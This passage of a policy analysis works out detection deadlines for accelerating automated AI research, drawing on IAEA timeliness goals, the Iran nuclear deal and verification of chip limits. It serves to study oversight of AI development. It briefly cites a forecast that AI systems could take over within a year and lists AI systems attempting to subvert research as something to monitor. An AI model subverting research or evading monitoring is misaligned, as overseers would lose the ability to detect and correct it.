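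The EU code sets reporting deadlines by type of harm. A company has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. These deadlines reflect how urgently authorities need to know about harm that has already occurred.

The code also calls for companies to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk their existing models have reached. It lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities that can contribute to systemic risk. A company could use these estimates to set a detection deadline, but the code does not require this. A company must update the safety reports for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, regardless of how soon it expects to reach the next level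 of risk.

The FRONTIER bill's auditor schedule is more responsive because it depends on how risks are changing. But the bill would not require the auditor to estimate the time to danger or subtract the response time from it, and the six-month limit has no stated technical basis.

IFP treats it as an open question how much time policymakers would have to decide what to do if AI capabilities kept growing exponentially. Without an answer, legislators have little basis for deriving a deadline from the danger.

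### Why the rules start at discovery

One reason is legal certainty, since a company can usually tell from its emails and records when it discovered an incident, whereas gradual automation has no obvious starting date. Lawmakers may also hesitate to punish a company for failing to report something it did not know about. New York's governor objected to the first version of the RAISE Act partly because it was not specific enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

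Cost also matters, because reporting a known incident costs much less than continuously measuring how fast research is moving. California's legislature wanted to follow the most advanced models without burdening smaller companies. IFP similarly recommends measures that are cheap or would be useful even if research automation turns out not to be dangerous.

Companies want to protect trade secrets, and detailed reports could help competitors or thieves. California therefore limits access to reports on internal use and exempts incident reports from public records requests. CalMatters (2025) notes that even the versions shared with legislators and the governor may omit information that companies call trade secrets.

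A deadline for detecting an event could discourage honesty. Suppose a company had 60 days to detect an event and discovered it after 90. It would already have broken the rule, and might stay silent and hope that nobody else found out. This risk is a stronger reason than secrecy for starting the clock at discovery, because a company could report privately under a detection deadline too. Regulators could reduce the risk by penalizing late detection much less than concealment.

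The present design also rewards weak monitoring, because a company that monitors well has more incidents it must report and its reporting deadlines start sooner. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that California does not require a company to report a serious danger to the Office of Emergency Services before an incident, and that it is unclear what happens after the office receives a report. Employees can report concerns themselves, but they may lack the evidence to show that research has sped up.

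Legislators in Washington have paid more attention to emergency powers. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a proposal to let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down models in certain emergencies. A company that ignored the order could be penalized up to $20 million a day. The power would do little against a dangerous acceleration that nobody had noticed.

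Existing state laws could make a detection deadline binding if a company adopted one. Large developers in California must publish a safety framework and comply with it, and New York will require the same. If a company promised in its framework to measure its rate of progress every month, skipping a measurement could break the law. New York's attorney general could seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for a large developer, the first penalty would be at most 0.2% of that revenue. The company could also weaken its promise, as long as it published the new framework and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

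## How could a detection deadline for AI research be calculated?

The detection deadline is the time to danger minus the response time. Analysts need part of it to study the evidence, and the rest is the longest acceptable gap between observations. With one plausible set of figures, the gap is 13 weeks, so quarterly data might be enough. If the time to danger is short enough, the result is negative, and monitoring would not help unless governments and companies could respond faster. The figures that follow are illustrative, and several are guesses.

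### The basic calculation

Unlike the IAEA's rule, a deadline for AI research could include the response time from the start:

**detection deadline = time to danger − response time**

Before the deadline, observers have to wait for the next set of data and then work out what it means. The longest wait they can afford is:

**longest gap between observations = time to danger − response time − analysis time**

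Suppose the deadline is counted from when AI progress reaches twice its old rate, and dangerous capabilities are 50 weeks away at that point, as in the earlier worked example. Suppose also that governments and companies need 26 weeks to respond, and analysts need 11 weeks, the time METR spent on its assessment at Anthropic. The detection deadline is 50 − 26 = 24 weeks, and the longest gap between checks is 24 − 11 = 13 weeks.

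In the worst case, the change happens just after an observation. If observers collect data on 1 January and progress doubles the next day, they next collect data on 2 April and finish analysing it on 18 June. The response is complete on 17 December, one day before the dangerous capabilities arrive.

That leaves no time for delay. If the company did the analysis itself and then took 15 days to report the result, as California allows for most incidents, the reporting would take about two of the 13 weeks.

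The calculation also assumes that the change shows up in the data as soon as it happens, but test scores lag behind. In the earlier example, analysts needed about six months of new models to see a doubling in the trend. Subtracting those 26 weeks as well turns the 13 weeks into −13, so test scores would show the change too late, however often anyone checked them. The quarterly data would have to include something that changes sooner, such as records of how researchers spend their time or the company's own forecasts.

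### If one look is not enough

Quarterly data would be enough only if a single check always revealed the change. If each check has a 50% chance of revealing it, four independent checks have a 94% chance of revealing it at least once. All four have to fit into the 13 weeks, so observers need to check about every three weeks.

With better evidence, observers could look less often. If each look had an 80% chance of detecting automation, two would be enough, one every six and a half weeks. With a 20% chance, observers would need 13, or one a week.

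Frequent checks take a lot of staff time if each requires a full analysis. Starting an 11-week analysis every three weeks means running up to four at once. METR needed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for one analysis, so four would take about ten people at a single company. A permanent team could save effort by updating its previous findings and starting a full analysis only when something looked unusual.

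Observers who check at short intervals may also see almost the same thing each time. If a company finishes a new model every two months, observers who compare test scores every three weeks will often be studying the same models as last time. They would learn more by using different evidence each time, for example by checking computing records, then interviewing staff, then running their own tests.

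### When no schedule is fast enough

Now suppose the clock starts only when progress reaches four times its old rate. In the worked example, 24 weeks then remain:

**24 − 26 − 11 = −13 weeks**

The response alone takes 26 weeks, so even observers who noticed the change immediately and needed no time to analyze it would be two weeks too late. The table shows what would change the result.

| Case | Time to danger | Response time | Analysis time | Longest gap |
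|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock starts at twice the old rate | 50 weeks | 26 weeks | 11 weeks | 13 weeks |
| Clock starts at four times the old rate | 24 | 26 | 11 | −13 |
| Four times, with continuous data | 24 | 26 | 2 | −4 |
| Four times, with a response agreed in advance | 24 | 8 | 11 | 5 |
| Four times, with both | 24 | 8 | 2 | 14 |
| Twice, with a response that takes 14 months | 50 | 61 | 11 | −22 |

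**Starting the clock at a lower threshold** allows more time for detection, but a smaller speed-up also takes longer to detect. In the worked example, progress passes 1.5 times its old rate about 11 weeks before the rate doubles, so starting the clock there would extend the gap from 13 weeks to 24. But in the earlier example of test scores, analysts needed about ten months to detect a speed-up half as large, four months longer than for the doubling, and that delay would outweigh the 11 weeks gained. A lower threshold therefore helps only if analysts can use evidence that appears sooner, such as a new model's scores on research tasks.

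**Collecting data continuously** shortens both the wait and the analysis. Chan and colleagues observe that monitoring human researchers all the time would be impractical and unacceptable to people, but companies can monitor AI agents continuously and are already exploring ways to do so. The agents also leave detailed logs of their work. A company could therefore know every day how much of its computing power went to automated research. In the table, though, continuous data cannot make up for a 26-week response.

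**Agreeing the response in advance** makes the largest difference, because the response takes up more of the time than anything else.

### How long would a response take?

Past responses to nuclear dangers took from days to years. President Kennedy learned of Soviet missiles in Cuba on 16 October 1962 and announced a naval blockade six days later. On 28 October the Soviet Union agreed to remove the missiles, and the blockade ended on 20 November, five weeks after the crisis began. The NPT took about three years to negotiate and almost two more to enter into force. Iran took 14 months to agree to suspend enrichment.

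Kennedy could act quickly because he had clear photographs, a navy and the authority to use it. A government that discovered an acceleration in AI research would have weaker evidence and might have no legal power to slow the research. Clymer and colleagues suggested in 2025 that governments might need new powers to intervene rapidly.

Governments would also have to decide what to ask for. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to support work on tools needed to "pace" automated AI development. IFP considers the word vague and asks which research activities a slowdown should cover and what companies should do with the staff and computing power it frees. Officials who started on these questions only after an alarm could easily spend months on them.

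Safety measures take even longer. According to Clymer and colleagues, most of the safety practices that automated research requires take over two years to prepare. If the response included building them from scratch, the longest gap would be 50 − 104 − 11 = −65 weeks. Companies therefore have to build these safeguards before the 50 weeks begin, so that the response only involves switching them on or tightening them.

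The next table divides up the 26 weeks and shows how preparation might reduce them to eight. The individual figures are guesses.

| Step | Without preparation | With a response agreed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Check the finding and brief decision-makers | 3 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Choose a response | 6 | 1 |
| Obtain legal authority | 8 | 0 |
| Settle terms with companies and other governments | 6 | 2 |
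| Carry out the response and confirm that it has worked | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **26** | **8** |

A practice exercise would give a better estimate. A government and a company could simulate an alarm, go through the response with the people who would be responsible for it, and time each step. An untested plan might take much longer than eight weeks.

### What to agree in advance

IFP proposes an "if-then" form of pacing. Experts would identify which automated research is likely to create severe risks and set thresholds for it. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power to other work, such as serving customers, developing new applications, or studying how to make automated research safer. Under this proposal, AI might still improve much faster than it does today.

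Such an agreement should be easier to reach before an alarm than after one. People who doubt that research automation will speed up progress can accept a limit they never expect to reach, and those who fear rapid acceleration get a promise of action if they are right. IFP thinks concrete thresholds could make such compromises possible. It also warns that governments without a plan might react to a crisis with crude measures, such as a broad ban on new data centres.

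The consequences could also increase in steps, as in the comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose. In their proposal, a research unit that fails repeatedly loses permission to release anything, and the company has to withdraw the affected releases. In a detection system, a first alarm could lead to closer measurement and a confirmed alarm to a shift of computing power.

Leaders of the largest companies have shown some interest in common limits. Jakub Pachocki proposed them, and Kaplan replied that companies must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight because alignment is so uncertain. Kaplan also offered to work on shared measures. The two have not agreed on a measure, and neither proposal sets a deadline for detecting that a company has crossed a limit.

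### Deadlines for different levels of automation

The IAEA's 2001 timeliness goals ranged from one year to one month, with shorter goals for material closer to use in a weapon. A schedule for AI research could similarly shorten its deadlines as companies automated more of their research. At each level of automation, observers would look for the change that moved a company to the next level.

| Present level | Change to look for | Time to danger after the change | Response and analysis | Longest gap | Time between looks that work half the time |
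|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI assists, but people lead most research | AI leads half of the research | 63 weeks | 26 + 11 weeks | 26 weeks | About 6 weeks |
| AI leads at least half of the research | Progress reaches twice the old rate | 50 weeks | 26 + 11 weeks | 13 weeks | About 3 weeks |
| Progress is at least twice the old rate | Progress reaches four times the old rate | 24 weeks | 8 + 11 weeks | 5 weeks | About 1 week |

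The longest gaps are therefore about six months, three months and one month. The one-month gap is possible only with a response agreed in advance, so a company that reached the third level without that agreement would already be too late to get a useful warning.

The 63-week figure assumes that AI begins to lead half of the research when progress is about 1.4 times as fast as before, 13 weeks before the pace doubles. Real companies may not follow this order. Anthropic reported that Claude led only 26% of its research and development in August 2026, yet METR estimated that the company's pace of progress had roughly doubled by October. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extended the trend in Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead its research by mid-2027. An authority that waited until then would have kept Anthropic at the first level for about eight months after METR finished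 its work there.

A company should therefore move to the strictest level that any one measure indicates. This might sometimes be a mistake, but the only immediate consequence would be more frequent observation. An order to slow research down should require more evidence.

The share of research that AI has automated is also hard to measure. To decide when AI has automated most of a company's research, Clymer and colleagues instead ask whether the company would lose more productivity by giving up its AI agents than by laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. Managers could probably answer this without classifying every task, although they would have to rely on judgement.

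### Tightening the schedule

Small changes in the estimated time to danger have a large effect on the gap. If forecasters reduced their estimate by 12%, from 50 weeks to 44, the gap would fall by almost half, from 13 weeks to seven.

Forecasts can change this much quickly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster revisits predictions from only a month earlier about the length of software tasks that AI could complete by the end of 2026. The original median of 24 hours already included an increase to allow for a possible speed-up in the trend.

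An authority could therefore ask a panel for new forecasts every three months and after any unusually capable model appears. If the forecast time to danger fell, the authority would tighten the schedule immediately. If it rose, the authority would wait for a second review to confirm the change before relaxing the schedule, since one optimistic forecast is weak evidence. Each set of figures could expire after six months to prevent it from staying in use for decades.

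The authority would have to choose the panel before seeing its answers, because experts disagree so much. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6–12 months. Patel reports that Daniel Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Ege Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. A panel of people like Erdil would see little need for a deadline, while one made up of people like Christiano might conclude that it was too late to set one. The authority could combine the panel's forecasts and plan for the date by which danger has a 10% chance of arriving. This would give weight to the earlier forecasts without letting the most pessimistic member decide.

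### Relaxing it for companies that give more access

The IAEA allows longer detection times in states where it has broad access and finds no sign of hidden work. Greater access to an AI company could justify fewer checks because each would be more reliable.

Suppose a company lets auditors work permanently on its premises and see its internal data, which cuts their analysis time from 11 weeks to four and raises each look's chance of detection from 50% to 80%. At the second level in the table, the detection deadline is still 50 − 26 = 24 weeks, but the longest gap grows to 24 − 4 = 20 weeks. Two looks give a 96% chance of detection, so the auditors need to look only every ten weeks instead of every three.

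Bodkin and colleagues describe a published scheme with four levels of assurance that could help define auditors' access. From the second level up, outside auditors have deep access to a company for months and can interview its staff. An authority could test how often auditors at each level detected a known change and use the results to set the schedule.

This would also help offset the advantage that existing rules give to companies with weak monitoring. IFP argues that policies should not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies. But if the auditors were wrong, a dangerous acceleration could go unnoticed for longer under a slower schedule. The authority could keep some unannounced visits, and return to the faster schedule if the company withdrew access or gave false information.

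### Is the result too precise?

The 13-week result depends on uncertain estimates. METR's range for Anthropic's acceleration is 1.3 to 3 times. In the worked example, the low end gives a time to danger of 62 weeks and a longest gap of 25 weeks, while the high end gives 39 weeks and two weeks. The distance to dangerous capabilities and the response time are at least as uncertain as the acceleration.

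The problem remains even with more access to evidence. METR writes that much of the private evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it.

The calculation can still help people decide what to prepare. Suppose forecasters think the time to danger is equally likely to be 20, 35, 55, 80 or 140 weeks. With quarterly data, 11 weeks of analysis and a 26-week response, the whole process takes 50 weeks, which is fast enough in three of the five cases. Collecting data weekly shortens the process to 38 weeks, which is fast enough in only the same three cases. If the data stay quarterly but preparation cuts the response to eight weeks, the process takes 32 weeks, which is also fast enough in the 35-week case.

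Planners also cannot rely on the longer estimates. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's progress from accelerating further over the next year.

The objection is valid for laws that set a single permanent number, or that treat an acceleration factor of 1.97 differently from one of 2. It is much weaker against a few broad levels that an authority reviews regularly.

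### What would false alarms cost?

Checking every three weeks means about 16 checks a year. If each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 56%. Halting research after every alarm would be very costly.

A second, independent test could prevent most of these false alarms. If it also had a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of both tests giving a false alarm on the same look at some point in the year would be only about 4%. However, requiring both tests to agree would mean missing more real changes. If the second test recognised 80% of real changes, the chance of confirming a change within four looks would fall from 94% to 87%.

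The harm from a false alarm also depends on how the company responds. Under IFP's proposal, the company would use its computing power for customers or safety research instead of leaving it idle. It would lose some progress, and perhaps some of its lead over competitors, but the customer or safety work could still be valuable.

These replies are convincing at the first two levels, where there is time for a second test. If that test took four weeks, the longest gap would fall from 13 weeks to nine at the second level and from five weeks to one at the third. An authority at the third level might then have to act on a single uncertain result, so the objection would still apply there.

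### Could companies shape the evidence?

The most serious objection is that companies control most of the evidence about their own research. They choose what to record, which models to test, when to call a model finished and how to describe the results. For example, the public version of Anthropic's August report sounded more certain than the private one.

A company can make detection harder without lying. Anthropic, for example, redacted METR's evidence to avoid helping competitors. A company might also concentrate on improvements that the chosen measure misses. If Ivanov's results for downloadable models also hold for the leading companies, a company could keep improving its models at about half speed or more while their perplexity stayed the same.

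Suppose a company's choices reduce each look's chance of success from 50% to 20%. Four independent looks then give a 59% chance of detection instead of 94%. If every look depends on the same misleading records, the chance could stay at 20% however many times observers look.

Evidence from several sources would help. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting so that companies can share sensitive figures without revealing them to competitors. They suggest starting with AI's part in high-stakes decisions, attempts by AI systems to subvert research, the division of computing power and the capital share. Outside organisations can estimate staff numbers and some uses of computing power from public sources. Bodkin and colleagues also propose letting auditors choose which projects to examine.

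Legal powers would make it harder to withhold evidence. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks Congress should ask for METR's full report. A subpoena cannot provide measurements that a company never made, because it can only reveal existing documents.

None of this gives observers anything like the IAEA's ability to weigh plutonium, and Kinniment and colleagues find that the relevant capabilities are becoming harder to measure. This objection is therefore stronger than the other two. A detection deadline could still be useful, but an authority would need independent access first. Without it, the authority could not know how often its checks succeeded and would have no sound basis for choosing between quarterly and weekly checks.

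## Could the time available be lengthened instead?

Governments could gain time by keeping AI developers further from dangerous capabilities, so that anyone who broke the rules would need longer to reach them. The 2015 nuclear deal did this with Iran, keeping it about a year from having enough uranium for a bomb until the deal collapsed. Similar limits for AI would be harder to set, because better AI speeds up AI research, and harder to check, because some important research needs only a few chips. Inspectors could start checking large data centres within weeks, but most technical methods for checking need years of development.

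### How the Iran deal gained a year

In early 2015, American officials estimated that Iran could make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in two to three months. That July, Iran, the United States and five other powers agreed on the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA). The negotiators chose its limits to raise this breakout time to about a year for at least ten years.

Iran had to reduce its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to about 6,100. It could use only 5,060 of them for enrichment, all of an old, slow model. It could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, compared with about 90% for a weapon, and keep no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium, measured as the gas that centrifuges use.

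These limits affect the two parts of a simple formula:

**breakout time = enrichment work still needed ÷ enrichment work the centrifuges can do each year**

Making one significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium from natural uranium takes about 5,000 units of enrichment work. Each permitted centrifuge did about 0.9 units a year, so 5,060 of them would have needed about 13 months. The permitted stockpile contained about 7.4 kg of uranium-235, less than a third of the 25 kg in a significant quantity. Starting from that stockpile instead of natural uranium would have saved about two months.

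The deal also gave inspectors a better chance of noticing a breakout early. They could visit the enrichment plants daily, measure enrichment continuously, and monitor uranium mines and the workshops that made centrifuge parts. If Iran disputed a request to visit an undeclared site, the parties had to settle the matter within 24 days.

If inspectors had needed a month to detect a breakout, governments would have had about ten months to respond. That is less than the 14 months Iran took to agree to suspend enrichment after the 2002 disclosure, but enough for sanctions or military action.

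### What happened when the deal collapsed

The United States withdrew in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits about a year later. In February 2021 it stopped allowing the extra monitoring, and in April it started enriching uranium to 60%, which takes about 99% of the enrichment work needed for a weapon. In early 2023, a senior American defence official put the breakout time at about 12 days.

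Governments therefore had much less time to respond just as inspectors were losing their best means of detection.

On 12 June 2025, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning, and the United States later joined in. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating at the time. According to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026), attacks in another war, which began on 28 February 2026, also hit nuclear facilities.

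IAEA inspectors have not returned to the Iranian sites bombed in June 2025. In the quarter before the agency's November 2026 board meeting, they inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in Iran. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes a confidential report in which the agency says it does not know exactly where the Isfahan enrichment plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

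The agency also cannot account for Iran's highly enriched uranium. Its last estimate, 440.9 kg, dates from 13 June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). At 60% enrichment, that amount contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA's old timeliness goal for such material was one month, but by the November meeting inspectors had been unable to check the stockpile for 17 months.

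The United States, Britain, France and Germany said at that meeting that no technical obstacle prevented inspections. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that the attacks had disrupted the monitoring and that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect (Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026)).

A limit on breakout time is useful only while someone can check it. Destroying Iran's centrifuges probably made a bomb take longer to build, but nobody outside the country can say how much longer without knowing where the uranium is or whether Iran has other working centrifuges.

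### A pause based on breakout time

A September 2026 essay on LessWrong applies the Iran deal's approach to AI. It proposes a limit on AI development low enough that a skilled team would need two to three years to get from permitted AI to dangerous AI, which it defines as systems that can improve themselves without human help or enable biological attacks.

The author wants the true time to be at least one year, so that slow-moving institutions can react. Aiming for three years allows for large errors. If the estimate were three times too long, governments would still have a year, whereas a one-year target would leave them only four months.

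The authority could also lower the limit. If someone leaked a method that made AI training 20% more efficient, companies might have to delete their best permitted model and return to a weaker one. The authority could also reduce the number of chips any organisation may hold, so that a team would need longer to reach the same capability.

The author is cautious mainly because AI progress speeds up further progress, so the last steps towards dangerous AI may be the fastest. Uranium enrichment doesn't speed up in this way, because a given number of centrifuges works at the same speed however much enriched uranium a country already has.

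That difference is real, although a nuclear programme can also be closer to success than it looks. Enriching uranium to 60% takes almost all the work needed to reach 90%, even though 60 is only two-thirds of 90. Experts can calculate how much enrichment work remains, but nobody can do the same for AI, so the proposed limit would depend on the same uncertain forecasts as a detection deadline.

Acceleration also makes it harder to gain time by returning to weaker models. Suppose a secret project starts at the old rate of progress and its speed doubles every six months, as in the earlier worked example. For the project to need one year to reach dangerous capabilities, the limit must be below those capabilities by 2.2 years of progress at the old rate. For it to need two years, the limit must be 10.8 years below. This calculation overstates the difficulty, because much weaker AI would not speed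 up the research so soon.

Reducing the number of chips would be more dependable. A project that worked at half the speed at every level of capability would take twice as long. In Gan's model, a project would have to lose three-quarters of its research chips to slow down that much.

The author's own estimates show that the two-year target would be hard to reach by deleting models. The author thinks AI is one to two years from fully improving itself, and that models anyone can download are six to eight months behind the best. Governments cannot recall every copy of those models. If companies deleted every better model, the breakout time might rise to between 18 and 32 months, which could still fall short of the target without strict limits on chips.

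### Slowing a company is not the same as lengthening breakout

Some proposals would slow research without removing any chips. One option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* would require companies to devote, for example, at least 70% of their computing power to customers and at least 25% to safety research that outsiders could see, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Independent auditors would check the split.

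Gan assumes that a company working at full speed uses half of its computing power for such research, and that progress rises with the square root of the computing power used. Cutting the share from 50% to 5% would make progress about 3.2 times slower. Dangerous capabilities that were 50 weeks away would then be about 158 weeks away. With 26 weeks for the response and 11 for analysis, the longest allowable gap between observations would grow from 13 weeks to 121.

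But the 158-week figure holds only if the company obeys the limit. If it secretly moved its chips back to research, it would return to its former speed almost immediately. The Iran deal was more robust because Iran had to dismantle most of its centrifuges. Putting them back would have taken time, and inspectors would probably have noticed.

Companies may still welcome rules of this kind. Fortune (2026) reports that no company can credibly slow down alone, because less cautious rivals could overtake it. It also reports that the companies want neutral, government-backed guidance that can be used to verify a slowdown.

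### A draft treaty with limits on chips and research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt work on superintelligence, has drafted a stricter agreement. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join. The table gives the main rules. An H100 is a high-end AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

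| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors and must use approved methods |
| Training with less than 10²² operations | Needs no approval |
| Keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s together | Allowed only in declared facilities open to inspection |
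| Research into more capable general-purpose AI, cheaper training or better AI chips | Banned or monitored |

Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations but about two years to perform 10²⁴. A small group could therefore do minor projects without permission but would struggle to train a banned model. The upper limit of 10²⁴ operations is strict. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took three times as many, and California's law on frontier models starts at a level 100 times higher.

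The draft restricts research because better methods would weaken the limits on training. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year. After two years, a permitted training run could produce a model that would once have needed nine times the computing power. To keep the same protection, the authority would have to cut the limit from 16 chips to fewer than two. A single breakthrough can also save years. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computing power needed by a factor of about seven.

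The head of the treaty's technical body could tighten the limits immediately for 30 days if waiting would be dangerous. Keeping the tighter limits longer would require approval from both the United States and China. This process is much quicker than amending most treaties, but either country could let an emergency limit expire by withholding approval.

Scher and colleagues also considered making breakout much slower by destroying AI chips and the factories that make them, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it because they think governments can track chips, and because people would lose the benefits of existing AI. Their draft still lets the leading countries cap chip production so that no party can build up a large reserve.

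Such a cap could help a pause last, because growing computing power shortens the time a cheating rival needs to catch up. In Gan's example, each country's gains from the agreement cover the cost of the monitoring it needs for only the first 18.9 months. Halving that cost extends the period to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause, which might need slower chip production as well as cheaper monitoring.

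### What inspectors could check within weeks

Inspectors would have to find the chips and then determine what they were being used for. Large data centres are the easiest to find, and Scher and colleagues think governments could locate them within days or weeks. They also think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with around 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), it is unclear whether current methods would work for a facility the size of a single rack of computers.

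Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, find that physical inspections could begin immediately if countries allowed access. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates inspections as usable now, but warns that they are labour-intensive and do not provide continuous monitoring.

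*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six mostly independent ways to check compliance. Three rely on people: protected channels for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The other three are security features inside chips, devices that intercept data travelling between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The table shows how soon the main methods might be ready.

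| Method | When it could start | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Visits, chip counts and cameras | Within weeks, given access | Misses undeclared sites and may not show how a company uses its chips |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | With little preparation | Depends on people talking or making mistakes |
| Limits on data flowing in and out of groups of chips | Soon, with minor changes to existing equipment | Prevents large-scale training but allows people to use finished models |
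| Secure processors attached to existing chips | Design and testing could take less than two years | Companies then have to install them |
| Strong security features inside new chips | Two to five years of development | Companies have to replace or modify older chips |

Using several methods helps because each can catch what another misses. But a government that limited a project to a few loyal people at a secret site might defeat inspections, interviews and foreign intelligence all at once.

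Baker and colleagues cover only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. They think states could eventually verify rules on projects of this size, but they expect determined states to get around the technical methods until researchers have improved them substantially. Scher and Thiergart add that a country might spread a banned training run across several smaller data centres, each with perhaps 5,000 chips, so inspectors would have to monitor more than the largest sites.

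### Why research on permitted chips is hard to see

Much AI research needs far less computing power than training a large model. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed around half of those methods with less than the equivalent of eight H100s, or about 10²¹ operations. Eight H100s is half the number of chips the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored, and 10²¹ operations is a tenth of the computing that would require approval.

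The draft would let companies keep running existing models for customers in large data centres, and running a model to do research looks much the same from outside. Power use might not show whether an AI system was answering a customer or designing a better training method. Limiting the flow of data between chips would not help either, because the limits are designed to let people use finished models.

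Scher and colleagues recognised this difficulty, writing that it is much easier to check whether someone is training a new model than to check what an existing model is doing. In August 2025 they thought existing AI was not obviously capable enough to do much of the research towards superintelligence. METR's finding that AI probably caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic makes that assumption look much weaker. A pause that left today's best models in use would require monitoring their work from the first day.

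Scher notes that many ideas work in small models but fail in large ones, so researchers have to test the promising ones with more chips. Inspectors who missed the original idea could still look for these later tests.

Inspectors could also monitor researchers. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, few enough that governments could interview many of them. AI agents would make this less useful because one researcher could run many copies, but inspectors could search the agents' logs.

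Scher lists 28 ways to check restrictions on research. Inspectors could use AI to review code and report only possible violations, so companies would not have to reveal trade secrets. Inspectors could also work permanently inside companies, as American nuclear inspectors have at power plants since 1978. They could also test new models for gains in capability that the approved methods do not explain. An unexplained gain would probably mean that someone had done secret research, but inspectors would detect it only after the research had succeeded.

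Whistleblowers might give earlier warning. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10–30% of the penalties it collects from their information, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could offer similar rewards, and asylum for people who expose their own government. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut the effort to 1–10% of its former level. The remaining researchers would be the ones with the strongest reasons to hide.

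### Are nuclear controls a good model?

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thinks nuclear-style controls on AI chips are possible because only one to three companies perform many of the steps in making them. By comparison, each of the nuclear-related goods that governments control has between six and 59 manufacturers. He proposes letting countries import the best chips only if an international agency certifies their AI regulation. A country that refused inspection would then have trouble replacing its chips or adding more.

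Critics doubt that governments can control chips as tightly as plutonium. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) cites reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China and predicts that Chinese companies will learn to make more of the technology themselves. Trained models and research methods are also software, so people can copy them indefinitely. If freely available models are good enough for most purposes, countries will have less need for the chips that governments control.

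Both sides have a good case, but for different activities. Secretly training a very large model would take thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, so losing a few hundred chips to smugglers would not ruin the controls. Testing a new method might take only eight chips, and a method that worked could be sent abroad in a file. Belfield accepts that his proposals would be much less attractive if algorithms improved significantly or companies could spread training across many sites. Research automation makes better algorithms more likely, so it could undermine the controls meant to contain it.

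The comparison can still be useful where the technologies differ. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She found that researchers use the comparison to identify both policies to copy and policies that would not work for AI. The uranium limits in the Iran deal would not work for AI, because AI has no stockpile from which anyone can calculate how much work remains.

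Inspections might not have to wait for better technology. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that the United States and China could verify a slowdown by giving auditors comprehensive access to their major AI companies. Supporters add that a country which refused access would give its rival grounds to sabotage its data centres, so both would have a strong reason to cooperate. Iran's experience shows the risk of relying on that threat. Attacks damaged its enrichment plants, but inspectors lost track of its uranium and have not been able to find it since.

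Access is also what China and the United States are least willing to give. Chatham House, a British research institute, thinks China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes, and that the United States has no incentive to restrain its AI industry through a treaty when it could regulate at home. It suggests that lasting rules may come only after a crisis.
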